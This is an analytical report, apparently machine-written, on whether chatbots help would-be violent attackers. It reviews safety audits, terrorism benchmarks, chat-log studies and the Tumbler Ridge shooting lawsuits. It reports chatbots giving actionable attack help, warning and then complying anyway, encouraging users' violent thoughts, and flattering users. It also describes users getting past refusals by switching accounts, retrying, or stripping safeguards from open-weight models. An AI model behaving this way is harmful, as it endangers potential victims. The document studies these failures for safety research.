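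The volunteers were not typical novices. They averaged about 115 on a test of non-verbal reasoning for which the average score is 100, and half studied a biological subject. Those who scored higher were more likely to succeed at growing cells, so less able people would presumably have done worse in both groups. It is hard to say whether a chatbot would help less able people more, by doing some of their thinking, or less, because they would miss its mistakes. Hong and colleagues found no sign of either, but they had too few participants to detect anything except a large difference.

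Misplaced confidence may have worse consequences for an offender than for a study volunteer. When Zhang's participants said they were 100% sure of an answer, they were right about 45% of the time with models and about 35% without. A wrong answer in the study lost a mark, but in a real attempt it might ruin materials that took months to get, injure the offender or bring the police.

Volunteers also work on assigned tasks for an hourly wage. An offender may care much more about succeeding and keep going for a year, or may lose heart after a week without pay or scheduled sessions. An offender can also abandon a difficult method for an easier one, as most attackers do from the start. The trials deal with viruses and computer systems, and none measured whether a chatbot helps someone attack people with a gun, a knife or a car. Researchers could not ethically have volunteers carry out such an attack.

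None of the volunteers wanted to hurt anyone, so their messages contained no warning signs, such as a grudge or the name of a person they hated. A real offender might reveal their purpose in the first message, and the chatbot might then refuse a question it had answered for a volunteer.

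## What chatbots do when a user signals harmful intent

To see whether chatbots notice warning signs and refuse to help, researchers have posed as people planning violence. These audits measure willingness, not uplift.

### Ten chatbots and a pretend teenager

The best-known audit is *Killer Apps*, which the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) published with CNN in March 2026. CCDH is a campaign group that wants tighter regulation of technology companies. In November and December 2025, its researchers posed as 13-year-old boys and tested ten popular chatbots on 18 scenarios (Engadget, *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*). Their accounts were based in the United States and Ireland (Better Internet for Kids, *Meeting with the Centre for Countering Digital Hate*, 2026). The scenarios included school attacks, assassinations of politicians and bombings of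 synagogues.

AI Productivity's *8 of 10 AI Chatbots Helped Test Users Plan School Shootings* reports that researchers posing as a boy first showed signs of distress, then asked about past violence, and finally asked about targets and weapons. They also left clues for the chatbots, such as racist or antisemitic remarks, according to Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*.

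Voronoi (2026) reports that the researchers sorted the replies into three groups. A reply counted as actionable if it contained something they judged capable of helping the user pursue violence, such as a reference to a weapon or guidance about a location. It did not have to contain full instructions. They also scored whether the chatbot discouraged the user.

Most of the results in the table come from the key findings reproduced in *Summary of a report on 10 chatbots to assist in violent crimes*. The figure for Claude's help comes from Voronoi, and the figure for ChatGPT comes from Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks*.

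| Chatbot | Gave actionable help | Response to the violent intention |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 100% | No reliable discouragement |
| Meta AI | 97% | No reliable discouragement |
| DeepSeek | Over half | Occasional discouragement |
| Gemini, Copilot, Replika | Over half each | No reliable discouragement |
| Character.AI | Over half | Encouraged violence in 7 cases |
| ChatGPT | 61% | Occasional discouragement |
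| Snapchat My AI | Under half (refused 54%) | No reliable discouragement |
| Claude | 31% (refused 68%) | Discouraged the user in 76% of replies |

In AI Productivity's *Study*, which collected 72 replies from each of ten chatbots, 75.8% of the 720 replies were actionable and 18.9%, or about 136, were direct refusals. Claude and My AI gave about 88 of those refusals. The other eight chatbots refused about 48 times in 576 replies, or once in twelve.

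The headline finding, that eight in ten chatbots usually help, depends partly on CCDH's choice of one half as the cutoff. Snapchat's My AI refused 39 times out of 72, and with so few replies, chance could easily have pushed its refusals below half. Gizmodo's *AI chatbots are mostly helpful when planning public acts of violence* calls the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour. But chance cannot explain the gap between Claude and Perplexity.

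CCDH did not compare the chatbots' replies with what the boy could have found without them, so its percentages do not measure uplift. Perplexity is essentially a search engine that uses language models to write up what it finds. An ordinary search engine would probably also have scored close to 100% on the same test, because it returns results for nearly every question, whatever the person typed earlier. In one conversation, ChatGPT provided maps of a school campus, which the school may well publish on its own website.

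CCDH could reply that a chatbot, unlike a traditional search engine, had access to the whole conversation and could have used it. Kaun (2026), CCDH's head of public affairs, argues in slides for a May 2026 briefing that Claude's results prove working safeguards are technically possible, and that most companies choose not to use them. The results show that a chatbot can refuse most such requests. But a chatbot that refused everything would have got a perfect score, so the results don't show how many harmless requests Claude would also refuse.

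The key findings don't show how the chatbots answered the same final questions without the distress and the racist remarks. Claude refused two-thirds of the time with these warning signs. If it hardly ever refused without them, it was responding to the apparent intention, but if it refused just as often, it was avoiding questions about weapons.

Meta responded that it had taken steps to fix the problems, and Google and OpenAI said their newer models had better safeguards, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Chatbots Fail Safety Tests*. Only repeating the test would show whether those claims are true. Character.AI said its platform carries disclaimers that all conversations are fictional. That is a weak defence, because the product encouraged violence against kinds of people who really exist, and a disclaimer doesn't make accurate information less useful.

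### A warning, and then the answer

In one of CCDH's conversations, Copilot wrote that it needed to be careful and then gave detailed advice about weapons. This is *hedged compliance*, a reply that first warns or refuses and then gives the harmful content. Even Claude seems to have done something similar. It discouraged the user in about 55 of its 72 replies but refused in only 49, and only about one reply neither refused nor gave actionable help. So in roughly five replies it must have both discouraged the user and helped.

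Tech Against Terrorism, Hadley's organisation, measured hedged compliance on a larger scale. For its Counter-Terrorism AI Benchmark, published in July 2026, it put nearly 2,500 single questions to 27 models, about 90 to each. Twenty-three of the models were open-weight and four were closed, available only through a service the developer controls. The organisation had listed about 150 ways terrorists could misuse AI, and this pilot covered 26 of them, in English only.

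In Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026), 57% of the replies were full refusals and 15% were hedged compliance, in which the model warned about the request but still complied. Anyone who scored the replies by their opening sentences could therefore have counted as many as 72% as refusals. The hedged replies also suggest that better detection would not be enough to fix the problem, because the model had already warned about the request.

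The testers also wrote each request in three versions with the same technical content. In one, the user openly intended harm; in another, the user gave no particular purpose; and in the third, the user claimed to be a researcher. Models complied with 17% of the requests when the user stated a harmful purpose and 42% when the user claimed to be doing research.

Those averages probably understate how much the stated reason matters to an ordinary model. The 27 models included two open-weight models whose safeguards other people had removed, and these complied with 89% and 100% of requests. If those rates were the same whatever the user's reason, and if the averages weight all the models equally, then the other 25 complied about 11% of the time when the user intended harm and about 38% of the time, more than three times as often, when the user claimed to be a researcher.

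This comparison, which is missing from CCDH's key findings, shows that models respond to a stated intention. To some extent they should, since real researchers study terrorism and have good reasons to ask about it. But a chatbot usually can't check who is asking, and an attacker can easily lie. Safeguards that depend on the stated purpose will mostly stop people who are careless, impulsive or honest about what they want. These safeguards may still be very useful, since some people who do harm are all three.

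Refusals also varied a lot by subject. Models refused about 80% of requests on explosives, but about a third of those on knives, improvised chemical weapons and getting firearms. They complied with roughly two-thirds of requests on avoiding detection and on using AI to plan or carry out operations. Hadley thinks developers built the safeguards around the questions they expected.

If the sceptics are right that most attackers choose simple methods, safeguards are weakest for some of the methods attackers are most likely to use. The sceptics could reply that nobody needs much instruction to use a knife, so a chatbot's failure to refuse matters less than it seems to. It is also harder for developers to decide whether a chatbot should refuse questions about knives, because far more cooks and hunters ask them than attackers do. The case for refusing is stronger for improvised chemical weapons,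 which few people have an innocent reason to make.

Neither a model's country of origin nor its openness predicted its safety ranking. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest, with China's MiniMax close behind. Apart from the two stripped models, two models from the French company Mistral ranked lowest.

### Comparing the answers with a web search

Unlike *Killer Apps*, the benchmark had a baseline. For each request, Tech Against Terrorism used software to run equivalent web searches and gather what a competent person could have found in public sources in a comparable time. It graded how much the model's answer added to those results. For chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons, it also considered whether the answer was accurate.

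By this measure, 32% of replies gave usable help, according to DW. If no full refusals gave usable help, about three-quarters of the 43% of replies that were not full refusals gave the user something that the search had not. The other quarter complied at least partly but added nothing useful. An audit that counted only refusals would not have distinguished between these two groups.

On the most dangerous subjects, 15 of the 27 models gave at least one answer that went beyond what was publicly available online, and nine gave at least one that was accurate and detailed enough to act on. These results are the benchmark's strongest evidence against the claim that everything is already on the internet. But they don't show how often each model gave such answers, because a model that did so once counts the same as one that did so every time.

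The comparison can show that a model's answer contains something that a certain amount of searching by software did not find. If the software gave up early or missed a good source, the benchmark would overstate how useful the model was. If the software was better than most people at reading and combining scattered pages, the benchmark would understate the model's advantage for a novice.

How much a chatbot adds also depends on how long the person would otherwise spend searching. Suppose a chatbot gives a complete answer in a minute, software finds 80% of the same material in an hour, and a person could find all of it in a week. The chatbot adds the remaining 20% for someone who would stop after the hour, but it only saves time for someone who would search all week. An impulsive person might lose interest by the second day, while someone who plans for months would hardly notice the delay.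 Hadley told DW that a determined person will eventually find most information, and that what models change is "speed, ease and comprehensiveness".

Nobody tried to use the answers, either. The laboratory trial suggests that an extra paragraph can be new and correct but still useless to someone who lacks the materials or skill. Rueben Dass, who studies terrorism at the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore, told DW that AI might provide information faster but was unlikely to make an attack more successful, because success depends on many things.

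Hadley treats the pilot's figures as a lower bound, but they could be too high as a measure of uplift. Specialists wrote the questions from a catalogue of what terrorists do, and a novice may not know which questions to ask.

### One reporter, two accounts

A Mother Jones reporter's simulation shows how much a chatbot's response can change on a second attempt. On April 14, 2026, the reporter opened a free ChatGPT account and asked questions that pointed more and more clearly towards a mass shooting, without ever stating a plan to kill. The safeguards took effect and held. The reporter then spent about a minute setting up another account and asked similar questions.

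This time ChatGPT helped with planning and praised the reporter's ideas during a conversation of about 20 minutes. The safeguards took effect again towards the end, failed once when the reporter gave a different reason for asking, and then held. The reporter could not tell why the second account got so much further than the first. OpenAI declined to answer questions about the test but said it had a zero-tolerance policy on such use and had already strengthened its safeguards.

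An audit would have counted a success for the safeguards if it had recorded only the first conversation, and a serious failure if it had recorded only the second. The former Boko Haram members whom Juelich interviewed also switched accounts after refusals, so the tactic is not limited to testers. A ban or refusal that applies to only one account does little if the user's next account starts with a clean history.

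The test was limited to one person's experience on one day, and the reporter had investigated mass shootings for 14 years, so the questions were better informed than most beginners' would be. The magazine's parent company is also suing OpenAI over copyright, as the article discloses. A threat-assessment specialist who read the whole exchange considered the approach valid and found the results very disturbing, partly because of what ChatGPT left out. Young people who plan shootings are often unsure about going through with it, and almost nothing in the replies addressed any doubts the user might have had. The replies included a few general lines about safety, but these were surrounded by practical advice and would not have helped.

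### What newer tests find

All these results are for particular versions of products that companies change every few months, and newer versions are not always safer. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models would try to persuade people on subjects such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to do so on extreme topics. Google's Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request, even though the researchers used no tricks to get past its safeguards. Writing propaganda is a different task from helping with an attack, so this doesn't disprove what Google said about *Killer Apps*, but it is a reason not to assume that a newer model has fixed an old problem.

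In October 2026 Tech Against Terrorism reported a much larger test of more than 130 models, using hundreds of requests. Three in five models failed. According to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026), a model fails if it scores below 90 out of 100 or gives even one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject.

That is a strict standard. If a model gives such an answer to one request in 200 on average, the chance that it gives at least one in 200 requests is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. So three in five models could fail even if each handled 99.5% of requests safely. Many did much worse, since the sample included models without safeguards, all of which failed. The standard makes sense for a developer, because an attacker might need only one complete answer. But it is a poor guide to how often an ordinary user would get one, and the failure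 rate can't be compared with the "around a third" from July, which counted replies instead of models.

Claude, the most cautious chatbot in *Killer Apps*, was among those that gave the GAO's investigators viable attack plans. A chatbot that rarely assists in one audit can evidently still help a persistent or skilful person.

Other testers no longer focus on requests for practical help. In *Can AI Chatbots Push Someone Toward Violence?*, Jankowicz (2026) interviewed Mackenzie Rice of the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque attacks in New Zealand. The foundation's Elevate benchmark tests how 11 chatbots handle users who explore extremist ideas or express a grievance. The chatbots seem to do worse in longer conversations. *Inside the Chatbot Extremism Loop* reports that mainstream models' average risk score rose from 1.6 to 2.1 as conversations continued.

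Elevate uses human judges, and a chatbot fails a conversation if most of them fail it. Rice explains that the foundation did not require unanimity because people disagree about what counts as harm when a user has not asked for help with an attack. Someone who rants about politicians may be venting or may be moving toward violence. This ambiguity affects every audit based on hints, including *Killer Apps*. Its researchers knew that the boy was planning violence because they had invented him. A chatbot has only the messages, and most people who send messages like his early ones are not planning violence. *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?*, which describes another benchmark in development, takes *Killer Apps* as a model for its use of expert validation and human scoring. Such checks make a scenario more believable, but they can't show how common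 it is.

Testers could address part of this problem by mixing their scenarios with real, harmless conversations that contain the same warning signs. They would then report both how often a chatbot helps attackers and how often it refuses harmless users, so a company could no longer improve its score just by refusing more.

### Safeguards that users can remove

People can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model, and the developer cannot recall the copies. In Tech Against Terrorism's October tests, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 out of 100 as released and about 3 after being modified, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). An audit of the original would have rated it among the safer models, but a high refusal rate for an open-weight model applies only to users who leave it unmodified.

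This limits what refusals can achieve, even if every company with a closed model perfects its safeguards. A person whom one chatbot refuses can try one that is more likely to comply, and then a model with no safeguards, just as the English thieves moved on to cars without steering locks. The help such a person can get therefore depends less on the average chatbot than on the most capable one that will answer.

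Moving to another model has drawbacks, though. A small model that runs on a home computer contains less knowledge than the best commercial ones, and the largest open-weight models need equipment that few individuals own. Removing the safeguards can also make a model perform worse. These obstacles may help explain why open-weight models disappointed the criminal forum users. The obstacles would shrink if someone offered a powerful model without safeguards as an online service. Tech Against Terrorism counted more than 29,000 listings for unrestricted models on Hugging Face, a site where people share models, but a listing doesn't show that anyone uses the model. Apart from one extremist chatbot, its researchers found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models they tested, though such use would be hard to detect.

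Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to make safeguards harder to remove and wants limits on the distribution of modified models. Hugging Face replied that it already moderates content that breaks its rules and that some of the recommendations could undermine open research. Nobody has publicly shown a way to build refusal so deeply into a capable model that removing it would ruin the model. Until someone does, refusals will work best against people who give up after the first one, and no audit has measured how many would-be attackers do.

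## Whether talking to a chatbot strengthens or weakens an intention to harm

Testers who pose as attackers don't want to hurt anyone, so they have no intention that a chatbot could strengthen or weaken. Researchers need conversations with people who did intend harm, but these are private and few people share them.

### Nineteen people harmed by chatbots

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyses the largest published set of such conversations, 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who, by their own or their families' account, had suffered psychological harm from using a chatbot. The researchers collected the logs through a survey they advertised from September 2025 to January 2026 and through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Some of the 19 had already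 appeared in news stories. The researchers excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion.

There were too many messages to read closely, so the researchers had a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, check them against a list of 28 behaviours. It flagged 133 messages in which a user seemed to express thoughts of violence towards others. Two researchers read all of them and kept 82. They also read the 81 messages flagged for suicidal thoughts and kept 69. The researchers then looked at what the chatbot did within the next three messages, which would usually include two of its replies.

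| What the chatbot did | After violent thoughts (82 messages) | After suicidal thoughts (69 messages) |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 59.6% (about 50) | 66.2% (about 47) |
| Discouraged harm | 16.7% (about 14) | 56.4% (about 40) |
| Encouraged or helped with harm | 33.3% (about 28) | 9.9% (about 7) |

The columns add up to more than 100% because a chatbot could do several of these things at once. The researchers' formula in effect adds two imaginary messages to the real ones, which makes estimates based on few cases more stable. The counts in brackets leave out those two messages, so 28 out of 82 is listed as 33.3%, which is 28 divided by 84.

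One sentence in the paper gives the share of cases in which chatbots encouraged or facilitated violence as 17%, but this is probably a mistake for 33.3%. The introduction and the caption of the relevant chart both give a third, and Moore and colleagues repeat 33.3% in their online summary. The 17% seems to be the figure for *discouraging* violence, 16.7%, rounded and put in the wrong sentence.

Chatbots discouraged self-harm more than three times as often as they discouraged violence, and encouraged violence more than three times as often as self-harm. Developers may have worked harder on suicide, which has been the subject of several lawsuits. A crisis line is also an obvious thing for a chatbot to offer a suicidal user, and there is nothing as well known to offer someone who wants to hurt another person.

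The percentages are uncertain because the researchers checked all the violent and suicidal messages by hand but not all the replies. In a small test, human readers agreed with the software's label for only 3 of 10 replies it had marked as encouraging violence, and 3 of 10 it had marked as discouraging violence. In one of the doubtful cases, a chatbot begged a user to put down a knife, apparently because the user was in danger of self-harm. If the software was wrong as often about the replies in the table, the 28 encouraging cases would fall to about 8, or a tenth of the total. It was probably right more often than that, since a reply to someone who has just threatened violence is more likely to be about violence than a reply from elsewhere in the logs. The contrast with suicide should remain after the correction, because the software was equally unreliable about replies that encouraged self-harm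 and more reliable about those that discouraged it.

Only two of the 19 users sent five or more of the violent messages, so the percentages may largely reflect how chatbots responded to a couple of people. An encouraging reply can also count twice if it came just after two violent messages. Lead author Jared Moore called such conversations "edge cases" among these users, according to Futurism.

It can also be hard to tell how a reply affected the user. One user threatened to kill people at an AI company because he believed the company had killed his AI girlfriend. The chatbot suggested that he try to bring her back first, and then take revenge if he still wanted to. The reply endorsed the violence but also suggested delaying it, and we can't tell from the text alone which mattered more to him. Acknowledging someone's anger isn't necessarily a fault, either. The researchers counted replies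 that accepted the feeling without endorsing the act, and they cite clinical work suggesting that talking about thoughts of harming others can help patients.

The logs are good evidence that chatbots have encouraged people who said they wanted to hurt others, but not of how often this happens, because Moore and colleagues looked for people who had come to harm. Someone a chatbot had talked out of an attack would have had little reason to answer the survey or join a support group. The researchers also didn't test whether users wrote more violent messages after encouragement than after discouragement. Their short accounts of what went wrong in the 19 cases mention one suicide and no attack on anyone else.

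### Staged conversations about extremism

Researchers who write the user's side of a conversation themselves can put similar questions to every chatbot. For their July 2026 report, Dukić and colleagues tested ten systems on antisemitism, misogyny and hatred of migrants. They divided each subject into three phases:

- In *extremist priming*, the user is curious or aggrieved but does not yet hold extremist views.
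- In *reinforcement*, the user already holds them.
- In *behavioural escalation*, the user wants to act on them.

Two analysts each held a separate ten-prompt conversation with every system on every subject in every phase, producing 180 conversations (10 × 3 × 3 × 2) and 1,800 replies. They scored each reply from 1 (no risk) to 5 (critical risk).

Arya, the chatbot of the fringe social network Gab, produced a tenth of all the replies but three-quarters of the dangerous ones (162 of the 216 that scored 4 or more). The nine mainstream chatbots produced the other 54, or one in 30 of their replies.

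Only three of the nine were AI companions, but they accounted for 33 of those 54. This fits the worry that products designed for intimacy are worse at objecting, but the comparison isn't quite fair because the researchers had given the companions the personality of a loyal friend who was "judgement-free", edgy and unafraid to speak the truth. A companion that followed those instructions would be reluctant to tell the user off.

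The mainstream chatbots' average risk score rose modestly, from 1.6 on the first reply to 2.1 on the tenth. A score of 2 means that the chatbot engaged mildly with the subject without endorsing anything harmful. Two companion chatbots, Nomi and Replika, accounted for about half of the nine chatbots' combined rise of 4.5 points. Their scores rose by 1.5 and 0.8 points, while ChatGPT's rose by 0.3 and Claude's did not rise. In some conversations, Nomi rejected an extremist claim at first but had adopted it by the tenth reply.

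Dukić and colleagues suggest that risk rose as conversations went on because a chatbot's early caution may become diluted. Their method could also explain the rise. Only the first two prompts were the same for every chatbot. After that, the analysts worked from a loose script and could press harder wherever a chatbot validated something harmful or contradicted itself, so a conversation that started to go wrong could get more pressure than one that went well. The rise in risk therefore combines the effect of that pressure with the effect of length. Using a fixed list of ten prompts would have separated the two effects.

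The mainstream chatbots did not become more careful as the user came closer to acting. Their average risk was 1.8 in the priming phase, 1.6 in reinforcement and 1.7 in escalation. In the escalation phase, 9 of their 540 replies were vague about violence or treated it as a possible outcome. According to the report, no system suggested or encouraged violence, and even Arya argued for legal methods. That claim holds only under a narrow definition of encouragement, because the analysts also labelled 29 replies, 26 of them Arya's, as encouraging people to prepare for warfare or form vigilante groups.

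This result may differ from the chat logs, in which chatbots encouraged violence after up to a third of violent messages, because the people and conversations were very different. The longest conversation in the logs ran to 5,067 messages, and most of the chats were with GPT-4o, the model that OpenAI had made too flattering in April 2025. Ten prompts from an analyst may not reproduce what happens after months of intimacy with someone who is losing touch with reality.

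Claude had the lowest average risk, 1.1, and was the only model that consistently calmed conversations. It detected where the user's messages were heading, offered constructive alternatives and suggested talking to people the user trusted. This is the best evidence so far that a chatbot can respond to an extremist in roughly the way a sensible friend would. But the analysts were only playing extremists, so the test couldn't measure how Claude's replies would affect a real one. A real extremist might take the advice, or might switch to Arya, which has been in Apple's and Google's app stores since February 2026.

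### Agreement and apologies

Experiments can show whether a conversation changes what people intend to do. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three, with 2,405 people in total. In two, participants imagined being in a quarrel where users of an online forum had judged them to be wrong, then read a reply that either agreed or disagreed with them. In the third, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot built to be either critical or about as sycophantic as commercial products.

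People who got agreement felt more certain that they were right, and were less willing to apologise or make amends, than people who got criticism. Their willingness was 28% and 21% lower in the two imagined quarrels and 10% lower in the real ones, which is about half a point on the seven-point scale that participants used. In letters that participants wrote to the other person, which come closer to behaviour than a rating does, 75% apologised or admitted fault after criticism, compared with 50% after agreement. Whether people thought the reply came from a human or an AI made no significant difference to their judgements or intentions.

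So a short conversation can change what people intend, at least for a while. The experiments don't show in which direction a chatbot pushes someone who would otherwise have talked to nobody, because every participant got either agreement or criticism. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's willingness to make amends would have been 4.5 out of 7 without any conversation, and was 4.4 after agreement and 4.9 after criticism. Almost the whole gap would then come from criticism doing good. If the starting point had been 4.8, most of it would come from agreement doing harm. Critics of chatbots and their defenders can therefore both cite the result. (The researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as agreement, so a fair midpoint is hard to construct.)

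The quarrels were also mild. In the study's preprint, Cheng and colleagues explain that they looked for ambiguous conflicts, in which people's beliefs could still shift, and for fairly low stakes, to spare participants distress. A person set on revenge may be much harder to influence in eight turns, though months of agreement might have more effect. Refusing to apologise is also very different from hurting someone. The dismissed technician, for example, could stay furious with the employer for years without tampering with its computers.

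Participants rated the sycophantic replies as better, trusted the chatbot that gave them more, and were 13% more inclined to use it again. They were assigned a chatbot at random, but people with a grievance can usually choose their own, and these results suggest that many would choose one that agrees with them.

### Arguing people out of a belief

Chatbots can also have the opposite effect. *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) tested whether earlier attempts to correct conspiracy theories had failed because the counterevidence was too weak and too general. In the study, 2,190 believers discussed a conspiracy theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which tailored its evidence to each conversation.

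Participants' belief in the conspiracy theory fell by about 20%, and the effect was still there two months later. Costello and colleagues report that it also appeared in people with deeply entrenched beliefs and spread to conspiracy theories not discussed in the conversation. Someone who was 80% sure would end up about 64% sure, so many participants presumably still believed the theory. The study's public archive, *Data from* (2024), has included correction data since September 2026. Its description now lists 2,044 people with complete ratings in the main analyses, so the original figures need some caution.

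Several later experiments had similar results. *Just the facts* describes one in which 1,297 people had different versions of the conversation with GPT-4, and the effect persisted in most of them. ScienceUpFirst's *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* describes another, with nearly 1,000 people, in which the conversations reduced conspiracy beliefs whether participants thought they were talking to a human or an AI. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues found in *Dialogues on Democracy* that tailored conversations reduced inaccurate beliefs behind election denial.

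These are not independent replications, however, because Rand, Pennycook and Costello were involved in all of them. Their paper *Human-AI dialogue research* lists several among their own follow-ups. The same result from an outside team would add more than another experiment by the original one.

*Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, by Rabb, Levontin and colleagues, is the follow-up most closely related to violence, because such theories have been central to hatred of Jews for centuries. If someone wants to attack a group because of an imaginary plot, evidence against the plot might remove a reason for the attack. This could matter quite often, since more than half of the replies that scored 4 or 5 in the staged conversations validated or introduced a conspiracy theory.

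Many grievances contain no such mistake. The technician did lose the job, and the employer may have behaved badly, so there is no false claim for a chatbot to correct. It would have to argue instead that revenge is wrong or not worth it. The researchers also had the chatbot argue with people who had agreed to take part in a study. An angry user at home has usually asked for something other than an argument, and can leave as soon as the chatbot disagrees.

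The original experiment found some change in what people intended to do about conspiracy theories, not just in what they believed. But no published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to different chatbot conversations and measured whether they wanted to hurt someone or how much they supported violence.

A trial that measured actual violence would have almost no chance of detecting a chatbot's effect. Suppose that one in 10,000 people with a serious grievance commits an attack in a given year. Among 2,405 such people, as many participants as Cheng and colleagues had, there would be an average of about one attack every four years. A trial of that size would most likely record no attacks in its first year, even if one of the chatbots doubled the risk. This helps explain why researchers have often examined what chatbots write, seldom asked users what they intend afterwards, and hardly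 studied violent behaviour at all. Dukić and colleagues acknowledge that little data connects conversations on extremist subjects with what people go on to do.

### Why attackers' chat histories can mislead

Without trials, researchers can check whether people who became violent had talked to chatbots about it, but that by itself would not show that the chatbots influenced them. People who already want to hurt someone have more reason than others to start such a conversation. Dukić and colleagues describe users who look for confirmation of what they already believe, and others who want reassurance or justification when they are close to acting. Some will want practical help. In all these cases the intention comes before the conversation, so the two will appear together even if the chatbot has no influence.

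The effect can be very large. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 of a million users have a strong intention to harm. Half of those 1,000 discuss violence with a chatbot, while only 1% of the other users do, perhaps out of curiosity or for a novel. One in ten of the people with a strong intention later attacks, and talking to the chatbot doesn't change that rate.

| | Discuss violence with a chatbot | Do not |
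|---|---|---|
| People with a strong intention | 500 | 500 |
| Everyone else | 9,990 | 989,010 |
| Attacks | 50 | 50 |
| Attacks per 100,000 people | 477 | 5 |

The people who discussed violence with a chatbot are about 94 times as likely to attack as everyone else, although the chatbot had no effect on their risk. Now suppose that the chatbot calms everyone with a strong intention who talks to it and halves their risk, so that they commit 25 attacks instead of 50. Those who discussed violence with it are still about 47 times as likely to attack as everyone else, and anyone who saw only that figure would conclude that the chatbot was dangerous.

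People's choice of whether to confide in a chatbot can also distort the evidence in the other direction. A careful planner who knows that companies keep conversations may never mention the plan, while someone who half hopes to be talked out of it may mention it at once. The people who confide would then be less dangerous on average than those who don't, and chatbots would seem to calm people more than they do. Users also choose which chatbot to talk to. If the angriest people choose Arya and the more doubtful ones stay with Claude, Arya's users will be more violent regardless of what either chatbot writes.

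Knowing the order of events may not show whether a chatbot strengthened someone's intention to harm. Suppose a person's messages grow longer and more violent over two months. The chatbot may have made the person angrier, or the person may have lost a job and a partner during that time, which left them with more to be angry about and more time to chat. Moore and colleagues faced the same problem when they found that conversations lasted more than twice as long after romantic messages. They point out that romantic talk could cause heavy use or result from it.

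Studying changes that users did not choose avoids much of this problem. For example, OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o, which lasted a few days, gave people with grudges a more agreeable chatbot that they had not sought out. OpenAI could check whether users who had already written angrily about a particular person made more threats during those days than just before or after. Outside researchers cannot do this because they do not have the conversations. Even OpenAI's comparison would show only sudden effects, not the effects of months of agreement.

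## What known attacks and plots show

After an attack, police and lawyers can obtain chatbot conversations that researchers never see, and they know what the attacker went on to do. The lawsuits over the February 2026 shootings in Tumbler Ridge have produced the most detailed public record of this kind.

### The shootings and the two accounts

On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She killed five students and an education assistant at the nearby secondary school, and then herself. She killed eight victims in total, according to *‘Barbie with a body count’* (Andrew Johnson, 2026). She also wounded 27 people.

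A school shooter in Canada discussed mass violence with ChatGPT for more than a year, Gene Johnson reported for the Associated Press in *ChatGPT helped Canada school shooter avoid detection as she plotted mass killing* (2026). She and ChatGPT exchanged nearly 29,000 messages, an average of somewhat under 80 a day.

OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's first account eight months before the attack but did not tell the police. Its system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to NPR's *How ChatGPT helped Canadian school shooter plan an attack and avoid detection* (2026). The plaintiffs allege that a team of threat-assessment and counterterrorism specialists inside OpenAI urged the company to report her. OpenAI says its reviewers did not find "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for reporting, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged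 With Teen's Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Van Rootselaar then opened a second account on the same device and kept using ChatGPT. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April 2026 for the failure to alert the police.

Police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns from it, according to NPR. American prosecutors have charged a woman in Washington state with conspiracy. They allege that she chatted with Van Rootselaar for months, gave her advice, and agreed to livestream the attack. They also allege that she agreed not to call the police, even after Van Rootselaar said she had killed her own mother and half-brother. If the allegations are true, Van Rootselaar had a human accomplice, which makes it harder to tell what ChatGPT added.

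### What each side has told the court

By September 2026 there were 37 claims against OpenAI and Altman, according to Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*. The plaintiffs include relatives of the dead, the British Columbia government, and teachers and students who were in the school. For most of the year the public could not read the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT. In September, Mother Jones published what it said were extracts, but The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’* (2026) notes that the magazine did not disclose its sources. In December a federal judge rejected OpenAI's attempt to keep the conversations confidential, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). On December 8 the plaintiffs filed an amended complaint that quotes the conversations.

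OpenAI describes the same conversations very differently in its filings. It says ChatGPT refused over 1,800 times and sent 500 messages advising Van Rootselaar to get professional help. It also says many of her violent messages were fantasy role-play in which she travelled through time or stood 600 metres tall.

Both accounts could be accurate. If about half of the 29,000 messages were ChatGPT's, it refused in about one of every eight replies and recommended professional help in about one of every 29. That leaves thousands of other replies, some of which could be as bad as the plaintiffs allege.

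The number of refusals also doesn't show how many requests went unanswered. The plaintiffs allege that Van Rootselaar often got past a refusal by having ChatGPT try again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it refused 1,200 requests, she retried each one once, and it refused half again. That would make 1,800 refusals but only 600 unanswered requests.

The role-play defence is partly convincing, because Van Rootselaar could not have carried out a plan that required being 600 metres tall. But she also wrote about real places. According to Andrew Johnson, she told ChatGPT that she had access to firearms and enjoyed playing with explosives. In spring 2025 she wrote that she sometimes thought about doing bad things but hadn't done them. A count of the messages that mentioned real weapons, places or dates would be more useful than the statement that "many" were fantasy.

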